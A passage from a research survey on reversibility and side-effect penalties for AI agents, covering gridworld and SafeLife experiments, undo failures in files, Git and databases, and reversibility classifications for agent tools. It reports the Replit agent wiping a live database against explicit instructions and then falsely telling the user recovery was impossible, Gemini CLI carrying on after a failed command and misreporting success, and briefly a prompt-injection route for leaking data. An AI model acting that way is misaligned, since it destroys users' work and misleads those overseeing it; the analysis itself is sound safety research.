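where γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. With γ = 0.97, the value they used in their experiments, this limit is 1 if each trip takes one step and about 8.8 if it takes ten. Without a way back, the difference can be as large as 33.3. Actions that are quick to reverse are therefore always cheap. Irreversible actions can be cheap too, if none of the auxiliary goals depends on what they changed. This is how the penalty could ignore dust, but it could ignore a vase in the same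 way.

### Whether the penalty needs an ontology

Turner thought relative reachability started from the wrong idea. In the post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argued that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want, and that the size of the physical change is a poor guide. Losing one's keys or being locked in a room hardly changes the world, but it matters a great deal to the person. A commenter added that, conversely, moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri is an enormous physical change but makes no difference to someone who could not reach the money anyway.

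Turner thought that a designer using relative reachability outside a toy game must decide which states the world can be in, how much each difference between them matters, and what happens when the agent's ontology changes. He thought attainable utility preservation avoids these decisions. Its goals score states in gridworlds only because the agent observes the whole state, and in a realistic environment they would score the agent's sensory inputs instead.

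Krakovna was not convinced because, like Armstrong, she expected things nobody cares about, such as convection currents, to dominate a penalty of this kind in the real world. She thought randomly drawn goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Sensors too coarse to detect the molecules would help, because the agent would then merge states that people also treat as the same. But they might also miss something people care about, such as poisonous gas.

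She also questioned the claim that the method works in any representation. She argued that this holds only for representations that can express the true human reward function, and that a designer who does not know that function cannot tell whether a given representation qualifies. For example, a robot whose sensors register only the water level in a bucket cannot represent whose bath the water came from.

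Turner comes close to granting this in a note to his post. He says that an ontology that treats everything as a single state will not do, but that any ontology is fine "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". Krakovna's condition is nearly the same. The remaining difference is practical, and she seems right about it, because an agent that is unsure what people care about cannot check that its ontology meets the condition.

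Using sensory inputs does not remove the difficulty either, because a set of possible inputs is itself a coarse description of the world. Another critic of the method imagined an agent playing Go online against a friend. The agent permanently replaces the friend's moves with those of a simple program, but the screen still shows the friend's name. The agent can no longer beat the friend, yet it can do just as well as before at a goal that scores only what later appears on the screen. Turner replied that a goal that was really about the friend would include a check on who was playing. A careful designer could add such a check, but a random goal is unlikely to contain one.

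Turner's best argument is that forms of power such as money, energy and control over other machines help with almost any goal, so an agent that seizes them greatly changes its ability to pursue even meaningless goals. If the penalty is meant to stop an agent from taking over, which was Turner's main concern, it may hardly matter what the auxiliary goals are. The argument is plausible for that purpose, but it gives much less reason to expect the penalty to protect a vase, because a vase gives no one power.

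The dusty room example partly supports each side. Suppose every state gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, and the agent's attainable value is the score of the best state it can reach and stay in. The best of *n* such scores averages *n*/(*n* + 1). With ten specks of dust, an agent that stands still can choose among 2,048 states and expects almost 1. If it walks around the vase, it has two states left and expects 0.67. If it breaks the vase, it has one state left and expects 0.5. Walking lowers the expected value by about 0.33, and breaking the vase lowers it by another 0.17. This second drop is the same however much dust the walk disturbs. The agent can now be made to cross the room and spare the vase for a task worth about three times as much as avoiding the detour, compared with 2,047 times under relative reachability.

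But random goals still give a vase the same weight as a speck of dust. Suppose the detour around the vase disturbs two more specks than the direct route. An agent that takes the direct route breaks the vase but can still disturb either speck, both or neither, so it can reach four states. If it takes the detour, it can reach only two, with the vase intact or broken. Both penalties then favour breaking the vase. Correcting this requires changing the state space, the weights or the auxiliary goals.

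*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options rather than people's. A robot that locked someone out of their house and kept the key might lose none of its abilities. The paper proposes limiting harm to the person first, and letting the agent pursue its objective only within that limit.

Turner and Krakovna later softened their positions but did not reverse them. In a reply under his post, Turner conceded that the formal definitions were not quite right to use as an explicit objective. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still presents it as surprising that random auxiliary rewards make agents behave conservatively. Krakovna decided that independence from human values was not very important in itself, which fits her replies about the bucket.

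Newer work gives designers more choice over what the penalty protects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still penalises deviations from a cautious default action, but it replaces the auxiliary goals with any scores the designer chooses, including the judgements of smaller AI models. When those models supply the scores, the method's state space is in effect the set of states they can tell apart.

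### An auxiliary goal learned from pictures

Gridworlds have too few states to show whether either penalty would work in a more complicated environment. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test and warned that both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing state spaces. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. It might earn points for building grey patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns grow on the grid but don't affect the agent's reward. Researchers measure side effects by comparing where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent.

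SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for an agent to learn about goals that give each state its own random score. Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent learn a single auxiliary goal from pictures of the game, in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture and tries to reconstruct it, learned to reduce the pictures to a single number.
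2. That number became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of it the agent could collect from different situations.
3. The agent then trained on the game itself, usually for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing how much of the auxiliary reward it could collect.

The comparison was an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

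| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building grey patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building grey patterns among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Building grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These results are good, given that nobody designed the goal to protect green cells. But the improvement varies a lot between tasks, and the researchers tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels.

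Agents trained with a cruder penalty, which penalised them for every cell that differed from its original state, disturbed fewer green cells on two of the tasks. But they consistently earned less reward, and when yellow cells appeared at random, they wandered about and usually earned nothing. This penalty is as large for moving a crate that the agent can put back as for making a permanent change, whereas attainable utility preservation let agents move crates around with little penalty.

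The researchers also tried replacing the autoencoder with a randomly weighted sum of the values in a shrunken picture. This helped only slightly on three of the tasks, but removed 48 percent of the side effects on the task with yellow cells. The learned representation was therefore usually better, though an almost arbitrary one could sometimes work. Turner and his co-authors suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, in which case one goal can serve as a proxy for the rest. They also suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn, which would explain why it sometimes earned more reward. They could not explain why using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what they had found in gridworlds.

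The single number leaves out a great deal. Before training the autoencoder, the researchers shrank the pictures and converted them from colour to brightness. The auxiliary goal therefore treated a green cell the same as any other cell of equal brightness, even though the side-effect score counts only green cells. It could still protect green patterns if destroying them changed how bright a scene the agent could produce. An autoencoder also learns mainly about whatever most affects its reconstructions, so training does little to make it record something small and rare. The compressed number might not change when the agent destroyed a single cell, even if that cell were the only thing anyone cared about.

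SafeLife is also an easier test of Krakovna's objection than the real world. Much of what an agent can irreversibly damage there is living patterns, which the score is also based on. The game has nothing like the air in a room, whose countless irrelevant details a random goal could depend on.

### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

An agent can also try to learn which actions are reversible without any list of states or goals. If one observation always comes before another, something irreversible has probably happened in between. Film of a glass breaking makes sense in only one direction, but film of someone pacing a room could run either way. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to train a network on pairs of observations from an agent's own experience. The network receives each pair in random order and estimates which observation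 came first. If it can order the observations before and after an action with very high confidence, the method treats the action as irreversible.

The paper also proves how the two ideas are related. Let φ be the probability that an agent with a given policy returns to state *s* after taking an action there. Now take a state *s*′ that follows the action, consider runs that contain both *s* and *s*′, and let φ̄ be the probability that *s* comes later at two randomly chosen visits, averaged over the possible outcomes *s*′. Then

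φ̄ ≥ φ / 2.

A φ̄ close to zero therefore means that this agent rarely gets back, but the reason may only be the agent's habits. If a delivery robot always visits the kitchen before the garage, the order is predictable even though the robot could go back to the kitchen. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using agents that keep changing their behaviour and act partly at random.

They also prove that if such an agent takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state, and could reverse an action within *K* steps, then φ̄ is at least ρ^*K*/2. This guarantee is weak when reversing the action takes many steps. In one of their examples, from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, reversing a single push takes at least 17 moves. For an agent that picks one of four moves at random, the guaranteed minimum is about 3 in 100 billion, which no training data could distinguish from zero.

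The method did much better in practice than this guarantee suggests. The researchers used the estimates either to penalise actions that seemed hard to reverse or to block them outright.

- **Balancing a pole.** An agent that received no reward except the penalty learned to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for 200 steps, the maximum. In a longer version, an agent that chose random actions, with the hard-to-reverse ones blocked, balanced the pole almost indefinitely. The network had trained only on random attempts lasting 20 steps on average. The best of two standard learning agents managed 2,801 steps.
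- **Crossing a lawn.** The agent could take a stone path or walk on grass, which turned brown. With irreversible actions blocked, it learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass at any point in training, though it learned more slowly.
- **Sokoban.** Adding the penalty to a standard agent raised its performance on a set of 1,000 levels, all of which it learned to solve consistently. The estimates also matched the true reversibility of its moves closely, including some with long ways back.

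In all three games, the important changes are visible. The lawn would be a harder test if trampled grass stayed green while its roots died, because the order of the pictures would then show no sign of the damage.

Irrelevant details can also make reversible actions look irreversible. If a clock is visible in every picture, the network can use the time shown to put any two pictures in order, so every action looks irreversible. Any single visible feature that changes in only one direction, such as dust steadily building up on a table, would have the same effect. Relative reachability also gave dust too much weight, but it did so because dust multiplied the number of states. Raising the threshold for irreversibility would not help, because the network could be almost certain of the order every time.

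### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object that the order of observations depends too much on the agent's policy and that the network's limited time window can miss ways back that take many steps. They estimate reversibility more directly, by recording how often the agent returns to exactly the same state within *K* steps of an action. They also add a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a game about walking along a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent and improved the average score by 55 percent.

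Their own tests show that most of the improvement came from the rollback. A simulator can always return an agent to an earlier state, but a robot that has walked off a cliff has no action that would put it back. Counting exact returns also works only in a coarse state space. If the state included a speck of dust that drifted at every step and never came back to the same place, the agent would never return to an earlier state, and every action would get a reversibility of zero.

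A learned representation can also make everything look reversible. *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models* (2026) studies networks that describe the change between two video frames. One common check is whether the change from frame *x* to frame *y* cancels the change from *y* to *x*. Suppose the network computes a description *g* of each frame and represents the change as *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*). Swapping the frames reverses the sign, so the changes cancel for any pair of frames, including one of a whole vase and one of the vase broken, or two from unrelated videos. A perfect score on this check therefore does not show whether anyone could put the vase back together.

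Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested whether agents can keep learning when nobody resets the environment after a mistake. In one simulated task, a robot arm moves an object across a table, and a single setting controls how close the target is to the edge. If the object falls off, the arm can't retrieve it. As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of trials in which the object fell off rose from 10 to 95 percent. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. The object fell off as often as before, but the arm could always recover it.

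Several methods meant to help agents recover or stay safe, including the rollback method from *Learning to Undo*, were tested in a navigation task with an inescapable trap. With each method, agents got stuck more often as the trap grew. An agent that planned with a learned world model also got stuck while exploring, but eventually learned to cross the trap fast enough to avoid capture.

Shaik and Venkataraman also criticise methods based on the order of observations. Once an object lies on the floor out of reach, each picture looks the same as the last, so the order of the pictures can't be used to tell whether the object is resting harmlessly or lost. The objection is fair when such a method is used to detect whether an agent is already stuck. But the method could still have flagged the push that sent the object over the edge, because objects in that task never return from the floor.

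To get reliable labels, the benchmark saves the complete state of the simulation and searches for a way back. A successful search proves that the state is recoverable, but a failed one may have missed a way back, so the labels can overstate how much is irreversible. The researchers also had to define recovery, and they chose a return to the situations in which the task normally starts. They used different checks for different materials, such as whether the arm can reach a fallen object or whether a wire has bent permanently. An object that the arm lifts back onto the table counts as recovered even if the fall scratched it, unless the designers decided in advance that scratches matter.

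## Software agents that undo changes to files, code and databases

Language models now act as software agents that edit files, run commands and change databases for their users. Whether an agent has undone a change depends on what counts as part of the state. This is true even for digital records, which should be among the easiest things to restore because a perfect copy is as good as the original. Other people may also change the same files before the agent undoes its change.

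In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had programs make a change, try to undo it, and compare the result with a record of the original state. They listed what the comparison covered in each experiment. They used small made-up files, databases and web pages, chosen to test particular claims about recovery, so their results show how an undo can fail but not how often it does.

### Undoing an edit after a colleague has made one

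In Waghmare and Sufi's simplest experiment, the state was the exact contents of one text file. An agent saved a copy of the file, then edited it. In some runs, a colleague then edited a separate paragraph or the same line as the agent. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restores the saved copy regardless of later changes. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, after it and now, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

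| Colleague's later edit | Write the copy back | Write it back only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Separate paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

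Each result held for 4 out of 4 test files, which differed only in their characters and line endings.

By the strict restoration standard from planning, writing the copy back succeeds completely in every row, because the file matches the original again, but it also destroys a colleague's work. Let *s* be the original file and *c* the colleague's edit. The strict standard requires *s*, but the people sharing the file probably want *c*[*s*], the file as it would be if the colleague had edited it and the agent had not. The two are the same if the agent works alone, as it does in most planning problems. Designing side-effect penalties involved a similar choice between comparing the world with how it started and comparing it with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

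*c*[*s*] doesn't always exist. If the colleague corrected a sentence that the agent wrote, the correction has nothing to apply to once that sentence is removed, and the merge sensibly leaves such cases to a person. The merge can also succeed when it shouldn't, because it compares only lines of text. If the colleague's new paragraph discusses a figure from the agent's paragraph, the merge removes the figure and keeps the discussion.

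### Databases and version histories

SQLite is a widely used program that keeps a whole database in one file. Waghmare and Sufi defined the database's state as its rows and schema (the definitions of the tables), ignoring how SQLite arranges them in the file. Creating an ordinary table and then dropping it restored this state. This did not work for tables with the AUTOINCREMENT option, which numbers new rows without ever reusing a number. To keep count, SQLite creates an internal table, which remains, empty, after the user's table is dropped.

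Like the rewound film, the leftover table matters only for some purposes. A user who looks only at their own tables will never notice it, but a program that checks the full list of tables will find an extra one. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat dropping the table as compensation, which reaches an acceptable state without restoring the original one.

In another test, someone added a row to the new table before the agent dropped it. Dropping the table erased the row and returned the database exactly to its original state. A version that checked for rows added later left the table in place, which preserved the new data.

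Undoing a change to an existing value took more preparation. The tool made each update permanent before it reported back, so SQLite's rollback command could no longer cancel it. If the experimenters had saved the old value, they could write it back with an update that applied only if nobody had changed the row since. This worked even after someone had edited a different row, and it left the later value in place if someone had edited the same row.

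Git records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits, and programmers gather the changes for the next commit in a staging area. In their experiments with Git, Waghmare and Sufi counted four things as the state: the commit at the tip of the current branch, the staged files, the working files, and the markers that Git keeps during an unfinished merge of two branches. They left out Git's log of earlier branch positions, stored objects that no branch refers to, and some timestamps.

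The documented way to undo a commit is a soft reset, which moves the branch back by one commit without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, this restored all four parts of the state: the branch, the staged files, the working files and the merge markers. After a commit that completed a merge, it restored all of them except the merge markers.

Without the markers, Git treats the next commit as an ordinary one and does not record that it combines two branches, so the same conflicts may come up again in a later merge. Someone who looked only at the files would still think that the undo had worked. A model that leaves out the markers treats two states as the same even though they respond differently to the same command, which breaks the bisimulation condition.

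The soft reset also went wrong if a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. It removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. This happened because "go back one" refers to a position in the history, and the colleague's commit was now in that position.

Studies sometimes leave out of the state information that could be used to undo a change. Suppose a programmer stages one version of a file and then edits it further. If an agent unstages the file and stages it again, the newer version replaces the older one in the staging area. Git usually keeps the older version for a while as an object that no branch refers to, so an expert can recover it, but an agent that knows only the everyday commands can't.

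### Drafts in a closed browser tab

Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on what the page and the browser have stored. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five kinds of editor, closed the tab, and tried to recover the text either by opening the page's address again or by using the browser's command to reopen a closed tab. They counted only the text in the editor as the state.

| Editor | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the tab, Safari |
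|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Nothing | Final text | Nothing |
| Text box that saves for the current session only | Nothing | Final text | Nothing |
| Text box that saves every change on the computer | Final text | Final text | Final text |
| Text box that saved only the first edit | First edit | Final text | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

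An agent that learned from plain text boxes in Firefox that closing a tab is harmless would lose a user's work if it closed a tab with a rich-text editor. To the user both are boxes to type in, so a model could easily treat them as the same. Waghmare and Sufi ran the browsers in different ways, so they don't attribute the differences in their results to the browsers alone. They also caution that even when a box is empty, the text may be recoverable by other means.

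### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi use these distinctions in a scheme for deciding when an agent may act alone. The scheme has five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify the user |
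| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act alone |

R3 also includes changes to passwords, access rights, physical objects and the availability of a service. Any action the scheme does not recognise counts as R4.

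A change belongs to R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can already restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet only the first condition. The second condition makes the class depend on who is acting. If only an administrator can restore a backup, the same deletion may be restorable for the administrator but hard to recover for an agent.

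Waghmare and Sufi, with AI assistance, drafted a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools that AI models can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The protocol lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but has no mark for an action that compensation can fix. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the existing marks into their classes, 118 of 481 comparable tools got a different class from the one in the registry, including all 13 compensable tools.

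Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in 6. Waghmare and Sufi caution against reading this 50.7 percent match rate as poor accuracy, for several reasons. Sufi was the only reviewer and also a coauthor. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system, and some of the proposals were mistaken. The registry is a draft, so a mismatch doesn't show which rating is wrong. The registry's ratings and Sufi's were also based on different assumptions about who might see a change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures.

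The choice of tools also lowered the figure, because the review included every tool in R1 and R2, where disagreement was greatest. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry put in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. They matched for just one of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable. If each class counted in proportion to its size in the registry, the match rate would be about 74 percent, though that still wouldn't measure accuracy. The results suggest that people can readily agree on which actions change nothing and which can't be undone, but disagree about the actions in between, where the answer depends on the restoration standard and the available ways to undo the action.

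### Messages that someone has read

Suppose an agent posts a message by mistake and deletes it a minute later. If the state includes only the messages on the server, the deletion undoes the post completely. If the state also includes what people know, the deletion restores the original state if nobody has read the message yet. Once someone has read it, no action available to the agent can make that person forget it. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, makes the same point about an email that has reached the wrong person.

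An agent that sends a message by mistake often can't tell whether anyone has read it, so it can't be sure that deleting the message has undone the mistake. This may be why Waghmare and Sufi class any action meant to deliver content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

The rule is stricter than necessary in some cases. If an agent reveals a password and the owner changes it before anyone uses it, the people who saw the old password still know it, but it no longer works. The original state hasn't returned, but the compensation may have removed all the harm.

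But including everything that anyone knows would make almost every action irreversible, because almost every action leaves someone knowing something new, if only that a file has changed. Armstrong made a similar objection to tracking every molecule of water. Waghmare and Sufi avoid the problem by ignoring incidental notifications, such as the automatic email a team gets when someone edits a document, and classifying the edit by whether the document can be restored. They acknowledge that the line between intended and incidental disclosure needs clearer guidance, and that a reviewer who counts every notification will give higher ratings.

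An agent can disclose data just by visiting a web page. If it has read a customer's records, hidden instructions on a page could trick it into requesting a web address that contains those records, which would send them to the address's owner. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises a web visit from R0 to R4 if the agent has already read data in the same session, unless the user has approved the destination.

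This rule was tested on recorded runs of an AI model. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. Asking permission before every action that writes something would have caught 18 of these actions, while the rule would have caught all 29. It would have caught the other 11 because it treats a web visit as a possible disclosure. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule would have led to 1,904 permission requests, compared with 1,895 for asking before every write. A call to the same tool with the same address can thus belong in either R0 or R4, depending on what the agent has already read.

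### Reversibility as a fixed property of actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, take a simpler view. They consider users who change their minds while an agent is working, and they conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits how well it can adapt. They give each action one of four labels:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, don't change the world.
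- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a file is the inverse of creating it.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can reach a state that is acceptable under the user's new request. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one.

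Zhai and colleagues relate these labels to the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with another that compensates for it if the job fails later. For example, a program that books a flight and then can't find a hotel cancels the flight. The customer is again without a trip, but may owe a cancellation fee, and a record of the booking may remain.

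The method uses the labels to decide how far back an agent should go when the user's request changes. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, compensates for what it can and makes a new plan. In one test, an agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept its eight earlier steps of searching and drafting, and compensated only for the proposal. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided equally among seven methods, this method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while starting again from scratch discarded 11.41. The results were about equally good, scoring 3.07 with this method and 3.17 when starting from scratch, on a scale from 1 to 5.

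Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, a better planner or model can't avoid the consequences, because the available actions determine them. They note that this follows directly from their definitions. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the labels that mark actions as compensable or irreversible. Their experiments couldn't reveal a wrong label, because the tools were simulated and came with labels attached.

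Waghmare and Sufi's results suggest that a fixed label for an action's reversibility will often be wrong. Undoing a Git commit restores the state unless a merge was pending. Dropping a new table is harmless until someone adds a row. Even the four definitions depend on circumstances. Zhai and colleagues give deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action, but whether a backup exists depends on the current state. An agent that copies a file before deleting it can make the deletion reversible with tools it already has. Better planning can therefore make actions easier to undo later, which is consistent with their argument because it concerns actions an agent has already taken.

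They also never specify what the state of the world includes. Deleting a new file exactly reverses creating it if only the folder's contents count, but not if the folder's modification time does too. Their treatment of email leaves out the reader's memory, or at least assumes a correction can put it right, while Waghmare and Sufi class the same email as irreversible. In their scheme, the agent's own memory is a separate part of the state, and the agent can always return it to an earlier point by discarding the latest part of its context, which the people it writes to can't do.

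### Scoring reversibility from an ontology of tools

POLAR (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program that checks an agent's actions before they happen, makes more of its assumptions explicit. It uses an ontology, written by hand for each line of business, that lists which tools can undo which others. It also uses a description of the current state as a set of labelled values, such as the flight on a particular reservation. The program updates these values at every turn from a database and a record of what the agent has done.

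POLAR looks for a way to undo each proposed action and scores it from 0 to 1. In the formulas below, *w* is the ontology author's confidence in an entry and *l* is the loss that remains after compensation.

| Relation in the ontology | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly undoes the action | *w* |
| The action can be undone while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
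| Another tool compensates for the action | *w*(1 − *l*) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

For example, compensation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855. In the main experiments, POLAR blocked any action that scored below 0.8. A way back with several steps gets the score of its worst step, so ten steps that each lose a little get the same score as one such step. The cost budgets of Canonaco and colleagues instead add up the cost of every step.

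Whether an action in the airline ontology has an exact inverse depends on which values are labelled. The ontology contains no exact inverses, because a customer who cancels a flight and books it again gets a new reservation number. Rebooking therefore counts only as compensation. If the ontology left out reservation numbers, the same rebooking could count as an exact inverse whenever the seat and the fare were still available. The new booking is as good as the old one unless someone needs the original, for example because the customer has given the old number to a hotel.

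Whoever writes the ontology therefore decides which losses POLAR can detect. If cancelling a booking also gave up a seat next to the customer's child, and the ontology had no entry for seats, POLAR would miss the loss. Kang and colleagues describe the undo that POLAR proposes as a hypothesis. POLAR doesn't simulate the complete state after an action, and they did not test whether the proposed undo works.

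In tests with six AI models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains, of 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, were for the four weaker models on the airline tasks. Scores on the retailer tasks mostly fell. Many of the actions POLAR blocked there were returns and exchanges. It blocked them because their effects outside the system make them irreversible, but the customer may well have asked for them.

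It is also unclear whether the gains came from searching for a way to return to the earlier state. In a separate test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline ontology has none, so POLAR blocked nearly every action that would change something. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Blocking nearly all changes worked about as well, at least for this model on these tasks, so the gains are not evidence that POLAR judges reversibility accurately.

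### A deleted database that could be restored

Two incidents in July 2025 show what can happen when an agent has to judge whether an action is reversible without a tested list of ways to undo it. In the better-known one, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies, and Fortune (2025) reports nearly the same numbers.

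The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post by Lemkin saying "the rollback did work." Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, which is consistent with Vanlightly's account that he started the rollback himself against the agent's advice.

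Replit's documentation already said that a rollback returns an application, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint, according to a passage quoted in The Stack. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a statement reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) that the company had backups and a one-click restore, but that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documents. The lack of access would explain why the agent didn't know about the rollback, but not why it stated confidently that no version of the data survived.

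The agent correctly described the damage, since the live data was gone, but its transition model lacked the action that could restore the data. The agent that didn't know about last night's backup made the same kind of error. Lemkin's team had made a different mistake by assuming that the version of the application they were testing had its own database, when it shared one with the live version. In their model, a mistake during testing could not affect customer data. Replit responded by setting up separate databases for the test and live versions and giving the agent access to the documentation.

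The rollback works like the saved copy in the file experiment. According to Replit's documentation, it discards every change made after the checkpoint, whether by a person or the AI, along with the later part of the conversation with the agent. The agent could then lose its record of the mistake and of the user's complaint, which the user would most want it to keep. A user in this position needs a restoration standard that includes the database but not the agent's memory.

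### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

The other incident involved Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent from Google. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* attributes the report to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. There is less evidence than for the Replit incident, because all the published accounts rely on what Gupta wrote and on the agent's messages to him.

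According to Slashdot, Gupta wanted to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to where the folder should have been. It then listed the contents of the old folder, found it empty and concluded that the move was complete. When Gupta asked it to put the files back, it couldn't find them.

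According to the AI Incident Database, the moves overwrote all but one of the files. This would happen if the destination folder didn't exist and the move command instead renamed each file to the folder's intended name. Each file would then replace the one before it, leaving only the last.

In the agent's model, every move was reversible because it could move the file back. But that required the files to be in the new folder, and they never got there. The traveller's coarse model had the same fault, but Gemini CLI didn't need a finer model, since any ordinary model of a file system distinguishes a folder that exists from one that doesn't. Its mistake was to treat the new folder as existing when it didn't. The agent's check couldn't reveal this, because the old folder would be empty whether the files had moved or disappeared.

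The two agents made opposite errors. Replit's agent overlooked a real way to recover the data, and following its advice would have made a recoverable loss permanent. Gemini CLI relied on a recovery path that didn't exist, so it kept moving files that it could not retrieve. Concluding that a loss is irreversible is safer only if the model includes every real recovery path, and the Replit agent's model left one out.

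Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent's beliefs about what happened, and recommends backups that the agent cannot alter and a log of every operation. Gupta might have learned from such a log what had happened to the files, but only a backup could have restored those that later moves had overwritten. Checking the result of the first move would have been simpler and would also have worked. The agent could have looked inside the folder it thought it had created and discovered the problem while the first file still existed under its new name.

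## What happens to earlier judgements when an agent replaces its world model

Replit's agent and Gemini CLI could both have corrected their mistakes by learning one fact each, without changing how they described the world. Sometimes an agent has to replace its description of the world. It may learn that what it treated as one state is several, or that something it cared about does not exist. It stated its values and its judgements of reversibility in the old terms, so it has to work out whether and how they still apply.

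### Goals stated in an outdated model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this problem an ontological crisis. One of the paper's examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. Its utility function would then lack an input it needs, so the agent couldn't score any outcome.

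A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on a signal may tamper with it.

The paper instead translates the utility function *U*, which gives a number to every state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one. The utility of a new state *x* is then *U*(φ(*x*)). If *x* could correspond to several old states, φ gives each of them a probability and the agent averages their utilities using those probabilities.

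The method chooses φ together with a second function, φ⁻¹, which maps old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. The agent can then predict an action's result either directly in the new model or by translating its state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back. The method searches for the pair of functions that makes these two predictions agree as closely as possible for every action and observation, and does the same for predictions that start in the old model. This amounts to an approximate bisimulation.

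### A corridor with an extra square

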